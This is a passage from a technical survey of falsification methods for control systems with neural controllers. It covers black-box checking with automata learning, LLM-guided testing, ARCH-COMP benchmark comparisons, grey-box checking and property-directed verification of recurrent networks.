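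The tool did poorly where names give little guidance. With GPT-5 mini, it found a violation of the magnet's 3 percent requirement in one of ten attempts, after 97 simulations. Random inputs violated the same requirement in every attempt, after 39 simulations on average, under the competition's larger limit of 1,500. With GPT-5 mini, the tool found no violations of the 4 percent requirement, a requirement on a steam condenser with a recurrent neural controller, or the requirements for first and fourth gear, whose robustness has plateaus.

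All the benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen descriptions of them in training. Testing an unpublished system would show how much this matters, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not do so. However, GPT-5 mini did much better than the two weaker models on the hardest requirements, so current models may need even fewer simulations.

Each iteration with GPT-5 mini took 82 seconds on the transmission. Simulations took 0.2 seconds each in Shijubo and colleagues' experiments, so a random tester could run about 400 of them in 82 seconds. A language model therefore saves time only if the simulator is slow. It also retains nothing about the system beyond the ten runs in its prompt, but testing a new requirement takes only a new prompt.

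### Which results are comparable

The competition's requirements are the best common measure. The next table gives the mean number of simulations for four of them. All the systems have conventional dynamics without a neural controller.

| Requirement | Uniform random | FReaK (linear model) | DTFal (decision tree) | LLM-Falsifier | FalCAuN (automaton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | none | 4.8 | none | 1.0 | 448 |
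| Revolutions below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 7.6 | 2.1 | 51 | 1.0 | 128 |
| With low revolutions, speed below 35 for 4 seconds | 74 | 7.4 | 198 | 3.3 | 501 |
| Gap between the last two cars at most 40 | 10 | 3.6 | 170 | 1.0 | 198 |

The figures for random inputs, FReaK, LLM-Falsifier and FalCAuN come from the free format. DTFal uses only signals that stay constant between evenly spaced times, so its column is less directly comparable with the others.

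Kundu and colleagues compare DTFal with figures from the 2024 competition, where FalCAuN's averages are exactly twice those in the table (896 instead of 448 for the speed limit, and 256, 1,002 and 396 for the other three requirements). This makes FalCAuN look worse, but the doubling probably comes from a change in how the team counted simulations.

The remaining results do not belong in the same table. Silvetti and colleagues used the same kind of car model but different limits, so their figures can be compared only with the S-TaLiRo figures from their own experiment. Kundu and colleagues report NNFal's running times and the number of rows of training data instead of the number of simulations.

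On these four requirements, FReaK needs 55 to 93 times fewer simulations than FalCAuN, although both learn a model of the whole system. Black-box checking probably needs so many simulations here because of the kind of model it learns, since model learning as such cannot be the reason.

### What an automaton offers and what it costs

In the slowest version of the toy system, input a adds 3 to the speed and the limit is 80. A tool that observes the speed can learn the rule v → v + 3 from a single short run and predict that 27 a's break the limit. A Mealy machine needs 27 states, and the learner has to run enough tests to distinguish them all. If a adds 1, the machine needs 80 states, though the rule is just as simple.

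The automaton also needs a finite set of inputs, whereas FReaK and FalConN can propose any permitted value.

In return, the model checker covers every run of the automaton, however long, while a Bayesian optimizer only samples its model. FalConN's optimizer looks for a local optimum and sometimes stops without a solution. According to Kötz and colleagues, this is the most common reason FalConN needs more than one iteration. FReaK's optimization and the network verifiers in NNFal can in principle cover all inputs, but only for runs of a fixed length. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments with NNFal, the fastest verifier often ran out of time or memory.

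Exhaustive checking also lets black-box checking prove a requirement, provided the automaton passes a complete equivalence test. The other falsifiers described here have no comparable test of their models. But proving a requirement this way may be impossible for a control loop, because the loop may have an unbounded number of states.

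## Control loops with neural controllers

In a loop with a neural controller, the states that an automaton has to represent usually belong to the physical process. A feedforward network computes each action from the current observation alone, so it adds no states. Its size therefore matters less for automata learning than for reachability analysis, but the function it computes can still make the loop harder to learn. Networks with internal memory do add states, as the next section explains.

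### How the network affects learning

Suppose a small network decides what the toy system does on input a. It computes two scores from the speed v, 65 − v for "accelerate" and 0 for "hold", and the system takes the action with the higher score. Accelerating adds 30, up to the cap of 90, and input b still resets the speed to 0. Starting from 0, repeated a's give speeds of 30, 60, 90 and 90, as before, so L* learns the same three-state machine. A network with a million weights that switched from "accelerate" to "hold" at the same speed would also give this machine. Each simulation would be slower, but L* would need no more states or queries.

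The sudden switch between actions causes more trouble. Suppose the tester can also choose a starting speed between 0 and 15 and the requirement is again □(v < 80).

| Starting speed | Speeds on repeated a's | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 60, 90, 90 | −10 |
| 4 | 34, 64, 90, 90 | −10 |
| 6 | 36, 66, 66, 66 | 14 |
| 10 | 40, 70, 70, 70 | 10 |
| 15 | 45, 75, 75, 75 | 5 |

An optimizer that starts at 10 finds lower robustness at higher starting speeds, so it moves towards 15, away from the violations below 5. The model checker in black-box checking does not follow the slope of the robustness, so the jump cannot lead it away from the violations. However, the input mapper must include a starting speed at which a violation occurs. The two extremes, 0 and 15, are enough here, but they would not be if the violations lay only between 7 and 8.

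Switching can also add states. The speeds 64 and 66 give the same output, "ok", but the next input a produces "over" from 64 and "ok" from 66, so the learner needs a separate state for each. FalCAuN takes its output thresholds from the requirement, where the only threshold is 80. The tester normally does not know that the network switches at 65, so the learner can discover the switch only by running the system. A network with several observations can switch along many boundaries.

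A controller that keeps steering the process back to a target can make learning easier, because the effect of old inputs fades and different histories lead to nearly the same state. If there are two input symbols and the output depends only on the current input and the three before it, a Mealy machine needs at most 15 states, eight for the possible triples of earlier inputs and seven for the first few steps, when the history is shorter. If the effect of an input lasts for 20 steps instead of three, the limit rises to about two million. Learnability probably depends more on how quickly old inputs lose their effect than on whether the controller is a network.

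Automata learning also needs a deterministic system, but many policies trained by reinforcement learning sample their actions from a probability distribution. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) recorded 100 runs of a policy that drives in the video game Mario Kart. Each run had a different sequence of actions, although the track and goal were the same. A tester can make such a policy deterministic by always taking the most probable action, but this changes the controller, and the test can no longer find violations that depend on less probable actions.

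### Retraining

Retraining can change the automaton completely even if it changes the network only slightly. Suppose retraining lowers the "accelerate" score in the toy system from 65 − v to 55 − v. Starting from 0, the speed now stops at 60, so the system never outputs "over" and an automaton with a single state can describe it. The old witness aaa is spurious on the new system. Adaptive model checking, which starts learning from an old automaton, wastes a few runs here but still learns the correct one.

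The opposite change is more dangerous, and the old automaton helps less with it. If retraining raises the score from 55 − v to 65 − v, the old automaton has only one state. It therefore has no sequences that separate states, and the learner cannot tell from it that three a's in a row now matter.

Sakano and colleagues provide some evidence that retraining has uneven effects. They measured how well policies met STL requirements, changed the reward function accordingly and trained again. The satisfaction rate rose by 43.8 percent on average over six requirements in two settings, the game and a mobile robot. The robustness summed over all runs improved for all six, but the robustness of the worst run improved for only three. A tester should therefore check a retrained controller against every requirement again, including those the old one met.

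### The insulin-pump study

A study presented in December 2025 applied FalCAuN to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The system under test is an automatic insulin pump, which sets the dose according to blood glucose, connected to a simulator of a patient with type-1 diabetes. The tester decides only when the patient eats, so the input alphabet has two symbols, "meal" and "no meal". FalCAuN checked three requirements and found a violation after about 117 seconds, on an input that alternates between the two symbols. It also produced a Mealy machine of the whole loop.

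If the controller is a feedforward network, the states of this machine represent the patient's condition, which depends on recent meals and on the insulin still acting. Alternating meals could plausibly cause trouble because insulin acts with a delay, so a dose given for one meal may still be lowering the glucose when no further meal arrives. The machine may help an engineer find such patterns, but it is probably only a rough model, like the automata that Waga learned from the transmission.

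FalCAuN's documentation does not show whether the controller is a neural network. The README, in the copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, lists as examples a small Mealy machine, four requirements on the transmission and a pacemaker. It mentions neither an insulin pump nor a neural network. Waga's 2024 poster still listed testing neural networks as future work. The tool's *Examples* page now includes a Mealy machine written in Python, and some of the examples use a Python binding. Reinforcement learning tools are often written in Python too, including simglucose, a diabetes simulator described on ecosyste.ms' *simglucose* page. Most controllers trained by reinforcement learning today are neural networks, but the method can also produce a simple table of actions. The learned controller in the study is therefore probably a neural network.

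The study has no baseline and no repetitions, so the 117 seconds are weak evidence about efficiency. The input space contains only 1,024 sequences of ten symbols. If strict alternation from the start is enough to cause a violation, a tester could find one in at most four runs by trying constant meals, no meals, and alternation beginning with either symbol. Random sampling and these four patterns would both have been useful baselines.

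In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues cite earlier work that used the cross-entropy method, an established falsification technique, to test an insulin infusion system. The method draws random inputs, keeps those with the most promising results and shifts the sampling distribution towards them.

A result for one simulated patient may not carry over to another. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) compares learning algorithms for diabetes management on a clinical simulator. Policies that met the safety constraints during training frequently violated safety requirements on new patients. In black-box checking, a new patient changes the physical process and therefore requires a new automaton, even if the network stays the same. Kwon and colleagues restored safety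 with a shield, which uses a learned model of the dynamics to filter out unsafe actions. A tester would have to include such a shield in the system under test, because it changes the actions that reach the patient.

### The competition's levitating magnet

ARCH-COMP's levitating magnet certainly has a neural controller, which comes from a MathWorks example. Write Ref for the reference position, which the tester sets between 1 and 3, and Pos for the magnet's actual position. Ernst and colleagues give the requirement for the 2021 competition as

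□[1,37]( |Pos − Ref| > α + β|Ref| → ◇[0,2] □[0,1] ¬(α + β|Ref| ≤ |Pos − Ref|) ),

with α = 0.005 and β = 0.03. The tolerance α + β|Ref| is 0.065 when the reference is 2. Whenever the error exceeds the tolerance, a full second in which it stays below the tolerance must begin within two seconds.

The magnet may thus need up to three undisturbed seconds to settle. In the free input format, the reference can jump at most once every three time units. The fixed format divides the 40 time units into three constant segments. The table gives the mean number of simulations over the successful trials, with the number of successes in brackets if it is below 50. Each trial had a limit of 300 simulations.

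| Tool | Free format | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| ARIsTEO | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Breach | 96.3 (48) | 6.0 |
| falsify | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FalStar | 122.8 (36) | 177.0 (26) |
| ForeSee | 96.8 | 44.2 |
| S-TaLiRo | 26.7 | 68.0 (49) |
| zlscheck | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| FalCAuN | no result | no result |

The two tools that succeed almost immediately are not directly comparable with the others. The tool falsify, which uses reinforcement learning, changed its inputs once per time unit on every model except the steam condenser. This breaks the rule for jumps and never keeps the magnet's input constant for three seconds. The competition's checker could not detect this because it did not test the shape of the signals. The other tool, zlscheck, is not a black-box method. Its developers rewrote the models in the programming language Zélus so that the tool could compute how the robustness changes with each input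 value.

Breach's result in the fixed format suggests that the violation is easy to reach with extreme inputs. Setting each of the three segments to either 1 or 3 gives eight possible signals. Breach tries these signals first, and its mean and median are both six. FalStar also starts with extreme values but succeeded in only 26 trials, which is hard to reconcile with Breach's result unless the two setups differed.

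The 2021 validation adds almost no assurance that reported violations of this requirement are real. To allow for numerical differences, the checker accepted any reported violation with a robustness below 0.1, even if the robustness was positive. But the robustness cannot exceed the largest tolerance, 0.005 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.095, even if the magnet follows the reference perfectly. The checker would therefore have accepted any permitted input that a tool reported as a violation. Ernst and colleagues called the margin somewhat loose for this benchmark and expected to refine the margins for the next competition.

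They do not explain why FalCAuN has no result. One possible reason is that the requirement compares the position with a changing reference, while FalCAuN's basic inequalities compare a signal with a constant. Its newer signal mappers could define |Pos − Ref| − 0.03|Ref| as a signal, which the requirement would compare with the constant 0.005. If two reference values are enough, as Breach's result suggests, the input alphabet should not be an obstacle.

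### FalCAuN on the steam condenser

The 2021 competition includes one result for black-box checking on a neural controller. A recurrent network controls a steam condenser, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from time 30 to time 35. The tester sets one input between 3.99 and 4.01, but FalCAuN could choose only 3.99, 4.00 or 4.01. It found no violation in 50 trials, even when only the simulations for equivalence tests counted towards the limit of 300.

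In the free format, three tools found violations. S-TaLiRo and zlscheck both succeeded in all 50 trials, S-TaLiRo with 62 simulations on average and zlscheck with about two. Breach succeeded in 48 with 129 simulations. ARIsTEO, falsify and FalStar found none, so half of the six other tools with results failed as well. No tool succeeded in the fixed format.

The timing of the input may explain the difference. Breach used pulses whose period and delay it could adjust. S-TaLiRo allowed uneven intervals between changes and refined its inputs with a local search based on optimal control. FalCAuN can change the input only on a regular grid, and in 2021 its steps were at least one time unit long. If the violation needs pulses whose timing does not fit this grid, FalCAuN cannot find it, even with more learning. The recurrent network's memory may also have made the automaton larger, but the competition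 results do not separate the two effects.

### Search guided by neuron coverage

A tester who can see inside the network can use the activity of its neurons to guide the search. FalsifAI, a falsification method for neural controllers, does this by extending neuron coverage, an idea from the testing of image classifiers and similar networks. In the simplest form of neuron coverage, a neuron counts as covered once some test input raises its output above a threshold, and the coverage is the fraction of neurons covered so far.

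*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, the earliest from 2017. A typical method mutates a few seed inputs and prioritizes mutants that increase coverage. Ordinary software testing does the same with a program's branches and statements, but a network has few explicit branches, so these methods use neurons instead.

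Simple neuron coverage does not account for time, which matters for a controller that runs at every step of a simulation. Suppose one neuron in the toy network is active whenever the speed is above 65. Once a run reaches 66, the neuron is covered, and later runs cannot increase coverage by activating it again. But a run in which the neuron is active for one step may differ greatly from one in which it stays active for ten. FalsifAI measures coverage over time, so the ten-step run would count as new behaviour. The search can then continue from that run even if its robustness is no lower than that of earlier runs.

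Rewarding coverage as well as robustness could help with the plateaus and jumps that a neural controller causes. In the table of starting speeds above, robustness guides the search towards 15. Below 5, the network accelerates three times instead of twice, and such a run would count as new under a coverage measure that records how long each neuron is active. A search that rewards both may therefore also explore speeds below 5.

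The weakness of coverage-guided testing is that new neuron activity need not bring the system closer to a violation. The method assumes that higher coverage makes errors more likely to appear, but Guo and colleagues list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. A large network has many activation patterns, and most are presumably irrelevant to any given requirement. FalsifAI also uses robustness, which should limit the problem.

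Coverage could also guide the equivalence test in black-box checking. An input that activates neurons in a new way may make the controller switch actions where the hypothesis does not, which is the kind of difference the test is meant to find. The method would then no longer be black-box, and no one seems to have tried it.

### Searching over environments

The methods so far assume that the tester can choose an input signal freely. This is unrealistic for a car that steers by camera or distance sensor, because each observation depends on the car's position, which depends on its earlier actions. Elimelech and colleagues point out that the tester cannot generate a valid sequence of such observations without simulating the system. They therefore use the environment as the input, meaning everything outside the system that can affect it, such as the positions of obstacles on a road. The simulator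 then generates the observations as the car moves.

Their method, published in 2026, searches these environments with algorithms that robots use to plan their movements. They call it meta-planning because the planner moves through a space of test cases instead of physical space. Its parts correspond to those of ordinary motion planning:

| Motion planning | Meta-planning |
|---|---|
| position of the robot | an environment together with the car's simulated trajectory in it |
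| movement | a small change to the environment and the matching update of the trajectory |
| goal region | all cases in which the trajectory violates the requirement |

One suitable planner is RRT (rapidly exploring random tree), which grows a tree of the positions it has reached. Applied to test cases, it works roughly as follows:

1. Simulate the car in one initial environment and store the result as the root of the tree.
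2. Pick a random target in the search space and find the stored case closest to it.
3. Make a small change to that case, for instance by moving one obstacle, and update the trajectory.
4. If the new trajectory violates the requirement, report the environment. Otherwise add the new case to the tree and return to step 2.

The random targets make the tree grow into parts of the space it has not yet reached. The search needs only a test of whether a trajectory violates the requirement, not a robustness value. It can also use any knowledge the tester has about the system.

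The update in step 3 saves simulation time. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the moved obstacle first affects the car's sensors at step 60. The first 59 steps stay the same, so the simulator computes only the last 41. Optimization-based tools normally simulate each new input from the beginning. The number of runs is therefore a poor measure of the computation required, and Elimelech and colleagues measure the total length of simulation instead. Their 2024 preprint expresses this as the number of times the network has to compute an action.

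Older falsifiers based on planning also reuse parts of runs, but they build a trajectory step by step, adding a disturbance such as a gust of wind each time, and check the requirement on the part completed so far. This works for safety properties but not for a requirement such as "the car eventually reaches its destination". Meta-planning can handle such requirements because every stored case contains a complete trajectory, usually with a time limit.

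Elimelech and colleagues tested meta-planning on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural controller and report that it performed better than the alternatives. They also let existing falsification techniques search over environments, so meta-planning's advantage should not come merely from a better description of the inputs. However, the evidence covers only one kind of system. They treat the controller as a black box, so the method should also work for conventional controllers.

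Black-box checking is poorly suited to this kind of problem. If the tester fixes the whole environment at the start, the input is a single choice, and the automaton has no later inputs to react to. Ten obstacles with 20 possible positions each give 20¹⁰ environments, about ten trillion, and each would need its own input symbol. The tester could instead reveal the road one stretch at a time, with symbols such as "obstacle on the left" and "clear road". The learner could then reuse what it has learned about one stretch on the next, provided the car's sensors do not reach far beyond the current stretch.

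### Grey-box checking

Most of the methods above treat the whole loop as unknown, and the rest treat part of it as unknown. Learning the whole loop seems wasteful if an engineer already has a model of the physical process. *Grey-Box Checking*, by Elkind, Genest and colleagues, extends black-box checking to systems in which some components are known (white boxes) and others are not (black boxes). The components are finite automata that run in parallel and synchronize on shared actions.

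If the tester can run each unknown component separately, the procedure has these steps:

1. Combine the known components with the current hypotheses for the unknown ones, and model-check the result.
2. If there is a witness, extract from it the actions of each unknown component and test them on that component alone.
3. If every component can carry out its part, report a violation. Otherwise refine the hypotheses that were wrong and return to step 1.
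4. If there is no witness, run an equivalence test on each unknown component. If a test exposes a difference, refine that hypothesis and return to step 1.

Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with a data acquisition system whose interface is known but whose sensor and command unit are not. A "resume" must always occur between a "pause" and a "send". The first witness is the sequence "error, pause, data, send". Testing the sensor alone shows that it never reports an error as its first action, so the learner corrects only the sensor model.

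Testing components separately greatly reduces the number of tests needed in the worst case. Let the known component have m states, the unknown one at most n states, and the alphabet k symbols. The last column of the table uses m = 10, n = 3 and k = 4.

| Method | Upper bound on the number of tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the whole system | (mn)² k^(mn) | about 10²¹ |
| Learn only the unknown component, tested alone | n² kⁿ | 576 |

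The second bound does not depend on m at all. With several unknown components, it grows only in proportion to their number.

Much of this advantage can disappear if the tester can run the components only together. Elkind and colleagues still give algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the known component, but they also prove that the known component can make the unknown one much harder to learn. In their construction, the unknown component holds a secret set of half the letters of the alphabet for each of n stages. With ten letters and three stages, a tester with direct access could try the letters one at a time, in about 30 tests. The known component allows only sequences that guess a complete set at every stage, and the last action reveals only whether all the guesses were right. In the same example, there are 252 possible sets per stage and 252³, or about 16 million, combinations.

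A second construction uses two components that repeat with different prime periods, m and n. Two versions of the unknown component then differ only on sequences of length mn or more. With periods of 7 and 11, a tester needs 77 inputs in a row to notice the difference.

In the experiments, running two kinds of equivalence test together worked best, because each could use the differences found by the other. One enumerates all automata up to a certain size, and the other is a version of the W-method that skips redundant orderings of independent actions. The combination seemed to speed up the search by several orders of magnitude, but none of this work involved neural networks.

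A feedforward controller seems well suited to the role of unknown component. It has no memory, so as a Mealy machine it has a single state, and learning it means recording one output for each input symbol. This requires evaluating the network but not running any simulations. For the cruise controller with five observations, dividing each observation into 20 ranges gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million symbols, a manageable number of evaluations for a small network.

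But the table is correct only if the network chooses the same action everywhere within a range. In the toy loop, the network accelerates at some speeds between 60 and 70 and holds at others, so one sample cannot represent that range. Narrower ranges reduce the error but require many more symbols. The method also needs a finite automaton for the physical process, so the tester has to approximate a real-valued process in the same way. Both approximations can produce spurious witnesses, and they invalidate any proof that no violation exists unless the tester bounds their errors.

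Testers often know the network but not the process, which is the reverse of what the method assumes. A developer usually has the network's weights, while the process may exist only as a compiled simulator. The unknown component is then the process, whose real-valued states automata learning handles badly. If someone else owns the network and it can run only inside the loop, the process determines which observations the network receives, and the lower bounds for joint testing become relevant.

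Grey-box checking therefore does not suit most continuous loops with neural controllers. It should suit a network that makes discrete decisions in a system with a known finite model, such as one that uses a few status signals to choose a machine's mode. When the continuous model and the network's weights are known, reachability analysis is more direct.

### Comparisons on neural controllers

The steam condenser's controller seems to be the only neural controller on which anyone has compared black-box checking with other falsifiers under common rules. Its network is recurrent, so no such comparison exists yet for a feedforward controller. Elimelech and colleagues review falsification methods that include optimization, motion planning, tree search and reinforcement learning, but not automata learning.

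Some related work checks learned policies against formal requirements without making this comparison. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to black-box checking. It combines a simplified model of a reinforcement-learning policy with model checking and falsification. Le, Shefin and colleagues note that the value of model checking depends on how good the simplified model is and how complete the recorded trajectories are. Black-box checking addresses incomplete trajectories by choosing new runs as it learns. It would be useful to know whether this finds violations with fewer simulations than learning from recorded trajectories and then searching where they are sparse.

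Sakano and colleagues compare each policy only with its retrained version because they found no directly comparable STL-based method for black-box robot policies. They also evaluate sampled runs and do not search for rare violations. A falsifier could search for these violations, and the violating runs it finds could then guide the retraining.

A fair test of black-box checking would run FalCAuN and an optimizer on the same feedforward controller, with the same permitted input values and number of simulations, and repeat every search with many random seeds. The magnet's 3 percent requirement is too easy to violate for this purpose, since random inputs also violate it after a few dozen simulations. A harder version with several related requirements would show whether a shared automaton saves as many simulations as it did on the transmission.

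No one appears to have measured how much an old automaton helps after retraining, either. The experiment would need networks from successive training runs, including some networks that violate a requirement earlier ones met. For each network, the tester would count the simulations needed when starting from the previous automaton and when starting from scratch. The toy example suggests that the old automaton helps least when a safe controller becomes unsafe.

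## Checking recurrent networks during automata learning

The steam condenser's controller is a recurrent network. At each step, such a network computes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from the new input and the previous hidden state. Its output can therefore depend on the whole input sequence so far, as a Mealy machine's can.

A recurrent network without a physical process attached suits automata learning very well. Resetting it only requires restoring the initial hidden state, and a trained network normally gives the same output for the same sequence. If its inputs are already symbols, such as message types in a log, the tester needs no input mapper. A membership query takes one pass through the sequence. The networks in the experiments below processed more than a thousand queries per second, while one run of a driving simulator takes several seconds.

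### Property-directed verification

In 2021, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted black-box checking to recurrent networks that accept or reject sequences. The hypothesis H is a finite automaton that also accepts or rejects each sequence, depending on the state in which the sequence ends. The requirement is another such automaton, A. Write L(R) for the set of sequences that the network R accepts, and likewise for H and A. The network satisfies the requirement if L(R) ⊆ L(A), which means that it accepts only sequences that A accepts. The procedure has four steps:

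1. Run L* on the network until it produces a hypothesis H.
2. Check whether L(H) ⊆ L(A).
3. If not, take a sequence that H accepts and A rejects, and run the network on it. If the network accepts it, report a violation and stop. Otherwise pass the sequence to L* as a distinguishing input and return to step 1.
4. If L(H) ⊆ L(A), draw random sequences and look for one that the network accepts and H rejects. If there is one, pass it to L* and return to step 1. Otherwise report that the network satisfies the requirement.

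Step 4 is only half of an equivalence test. It ignores sequences that H accepts and the network rejects, because a sequence that the network rejects cannot violate the requirement.

Suppose an engineer trains a network to recognize the input sequences that keep the toy system's speed below 80 throughout. It should reject every sequence that contains aaa, but it has learned to reject only those that end in aaa, so it wrongly accepts aaab. The first hypothesis accepts everything, and the model checker returns aaa. The network rejects aaa, so this witness is spurious. L* uses it to build a four-state automaton, which records whether the sequence ends in zero, one, two or at least three a's. The model checker now returns aaab, which the network accepts, so the procedure has found the error without any random tests.

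The automaton can also show that an error belongs to a pattern. In the example, more a's after aaa leave the automaton in the same state, so aaaab and aaaaab should be errors too, and they are. Khmelnitsky and colleagues automated this check by repeating loops in the automaton up to 100 times. If more than 20 of the resulting sequences violated the requirement, they counted the loop as a "faulty flow". They found such flows for 81 of the 109 violations in their main experiment.

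### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on how the tester draws the random sequences. Before each symbol, the sampler stops with probability p, and otherwise it adds a symbol drawn from a fixed distribution. The average length is therefore 1/p − 1. For an error bound ε and a confidence parameter γ, Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove two statements:

- If the procedure reports a violation, the network accepts that sequence and the requirement forbids it.
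- If the procedure reports that the network satisfies the requirement, then with probability at least 1 − γ, a random sequence violates the requirement with probability below ε.

The second statement holds for the same reason as in black-box checking with random equivalence tests.

Random testing without an automaton gives the same guarantee, so learning doesn't make the answer "satisfied" any stronger. Its benefit has to come from finding violations sooner or finding shorter ones. The procedure may also run forever, because a recurrent network can accept a set of sequences that no finite automaton reproduces exactly.

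### Comparison with random testing and full extraction

Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with at most 30 states and five input symbols, and trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on each. They required more than 95 percent accuracy on the training data. The 138 requirements accept everything that the original automata accept and more, so a perfectly trained network would satisfy them all.

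The experiment compared three methods, with ε = γ = 0.0005 and a limit of ten minutes per requirement. Random testing, which the paper calls statistical model checking, uses no automaton. Full extraction learns an automaton for the whole network and then model-checks it.

| Method | Violations found | Mean time | Mean length of witness | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
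| Full extraction | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Property-directed verification is clearly better than full extraction. Its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319.

The advantage over random testing is less certain. Random testing found 13 more violations, and an unnecessarily large sample probably raised its mean time. Under the paper's formula, it had to draw 16.6 million sequences before it could report that a network satisfied the requirement. The other two methods used Angluin's formula, which requires about 16,600 in the first test. At the speed in the table, random testing could draw only about two million sequences in ten minutes. The 16 searches that found no violation therefore probably all reached the ten-minute limit, which would account for 70 seconds of the 92-second mean. The successful searches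 would then have taken about 25 seconds on average, close to the 21 seconds for property-directed verification. A smaller sample would have made random testing faster, though it might have missed some violations. The shorter witnesses are a clearer advantage, since an engineer can understand 11 symbols more easily than 111.

A second experiment used seven networks that recognize chains of contacts through which a disease could spread, based on recorded meetings in places such as schools and a hospital. The requirement was that any two consecutive people in a chain must have met. All three methods found a violation in every network. Property-directed verification took 0.41 seconds on average, random testing 0.48 and full extraction 656. The witnesses from property-directed verification contained only two people, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned wrong connections.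 But the valid chains in the training data had 5 to 15 people, so these errors may instead show that the networks handle unusually short sequences badly.

The choice of random sequences in step 4 strongly affects how many violations are found. In the journal version, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them, with a limit of five minutes. They found 94 violations by sampling from the fixed distribution, 109 by sampling from the hypothesis automaton, and only 30 by searching for sequences on which the network's numerical score was close to the threshold for acceptance. A score near the threshold indicates that the network's classification is uncertain, which may have little to do with whether it violates the requirement.

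### Learning the set of errors

Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed learning the network's errors instead of everything it accepts. They extended the method in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). L* here learns the set

E = L(R) \ L(A),

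which contains the sequences that the network accepts although the requirement forbids them. To answer a membership query, the tester runs the network on the sequence and checks the same sequence against the requirement. The method needs no model checker, so the requirement does not have to be a finite automaton. It can be a grammar for balanced brackets, or even a second network.

If the network satisfies the requirement, E is empty and a one-state automaton describes it, however complicated the network is. A few simple errors may also need only a small automaton. But E can be more complicated than L(R). For the faulty toy network, the automaton for L(R) has four states, while the one for E has seven because it must record both whether aaa has occurred and how the sequence ends.

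If the learned automaton accepts any sequence, the network certainly violates the requirement, because L* creates an accepting state only after a query has found an error. If the automaton accepts no sequence and passes the equivalence test, the probability of an error is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. A limit on the number of states ensures that learning stops. If learning reaches the limit before the automaton passes the test, the guarantee still holds, but with a larger ε.

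Until the learner finds its first error, the hypothesis is empty and the equivalence test amounts to random testing. The tester would have to draw a sequence such as aaab by chance on the toy network, whereas the model checker supplies it in property-directed verification.

Mayr and colleagues compared their method with full extraction in several case studies. The times below are means over five runs, and the ranges cover different values of ε and δ.

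| Network | Requirement | Learning the errors | Full extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies action sequences of cruise-control software | A brake action needs an earlier acceleration, with no other braking in between | no error, at most 0.5 s | 68 to 135 s, with timeouts |
| Classifies sessions on a shopping site | No purchase with an empty cart | first error after 0.7 to 4 s, automaton after 103 to 191 s | 8 to 36 s |
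| Finds anomalies in file-system logs | Logs with message types absent from normal logs are anomalies | first error after 1 to 6 s, automaton after 456 to 555 s | not reported |
| Recognizes a control region in DNA | Accepted sequences contain the region | no error, 5 to 868 s | always timed out |

The cruise-control network classifies recorded sequences rather than controlling a car. Full extraction produced seven automata for it before the timeout, and five of them violated the requirement. All the witnesses were spurious, and testing two million more random sequences for each of these automata revealed no real violation. Property-directed verification would have used the spurious witnesses to correct the automaton, but Mayr and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

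For the shopping site, E took longer to learn than the whole network. The site's training data deliberately included forbidden purchases. The log classifier had made no such errors on a test set of 33,600 logs, so there the method found a fault that ordinary testing had missed. For the DNA network, the strictest result means that about 106,000 random sequences contained no error, which random testing alone could have established.

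### Numbers, nested structures and transformers

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removes some of the restrictions on the inputs by using automata with registers, which can store input values and compare later values with them. For example, one register is enough to check whether each speed reading is higher than the last, whereas a finite automaton would first have to divide the speeds into ranges.

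The requirement is that small changes to an input do not change its classification. An exact checker searches the learned automaton for a small change that violates this, and the tester runs the changed input on the network. If the network's classification stays the same, the tester uses the result to refine the automaton. Black-box checking alternates between checking and testing in the same way, but the registers in this automaton can only store and compare numbers, so it could not represent the rule v → v + 3 from the slowest toy system.

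*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) also handles very large or infinite sets of inputs. Its algorithm learns from recorded runs instead of choosing its own queries.

Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, learn models of nested structures such as balanced brackets. An earlier method needed access to a recurrent network's hidden state. Theirs uses only the network's "accept" and "reject" answers, so it also works for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The earlier method also recorded every unbalanced sequence as rejected without running the network on it. A transformer trained on balanced brackets accepted some of these sequences when da Silva and Yovine ran it on them, and the learned automaton grew from 2 states to 53.

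### Recurrent controllers in a closed loop

All these networks classify sequences. Khmelnitsky and colleagues consider the extension to Mealy machines straightforward, but in 2022 they still listed networks that interact with an environment as future work. A tester can alternate learning, model checking and replay on a recurrent controller too, if the system under test is the whole loop of controller and environment. Each query would then require a simulation. At five seconds per simulation, the 28,318 queries that property-directed verification needed on average would take 39 hours.

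The network's memory can also enlarge the automaton. If the hidden state stores one bit that affects later actions, the loop may need twice as many states as with a feedforward controller. Ten such bits could multiply the number of states by 1,024.

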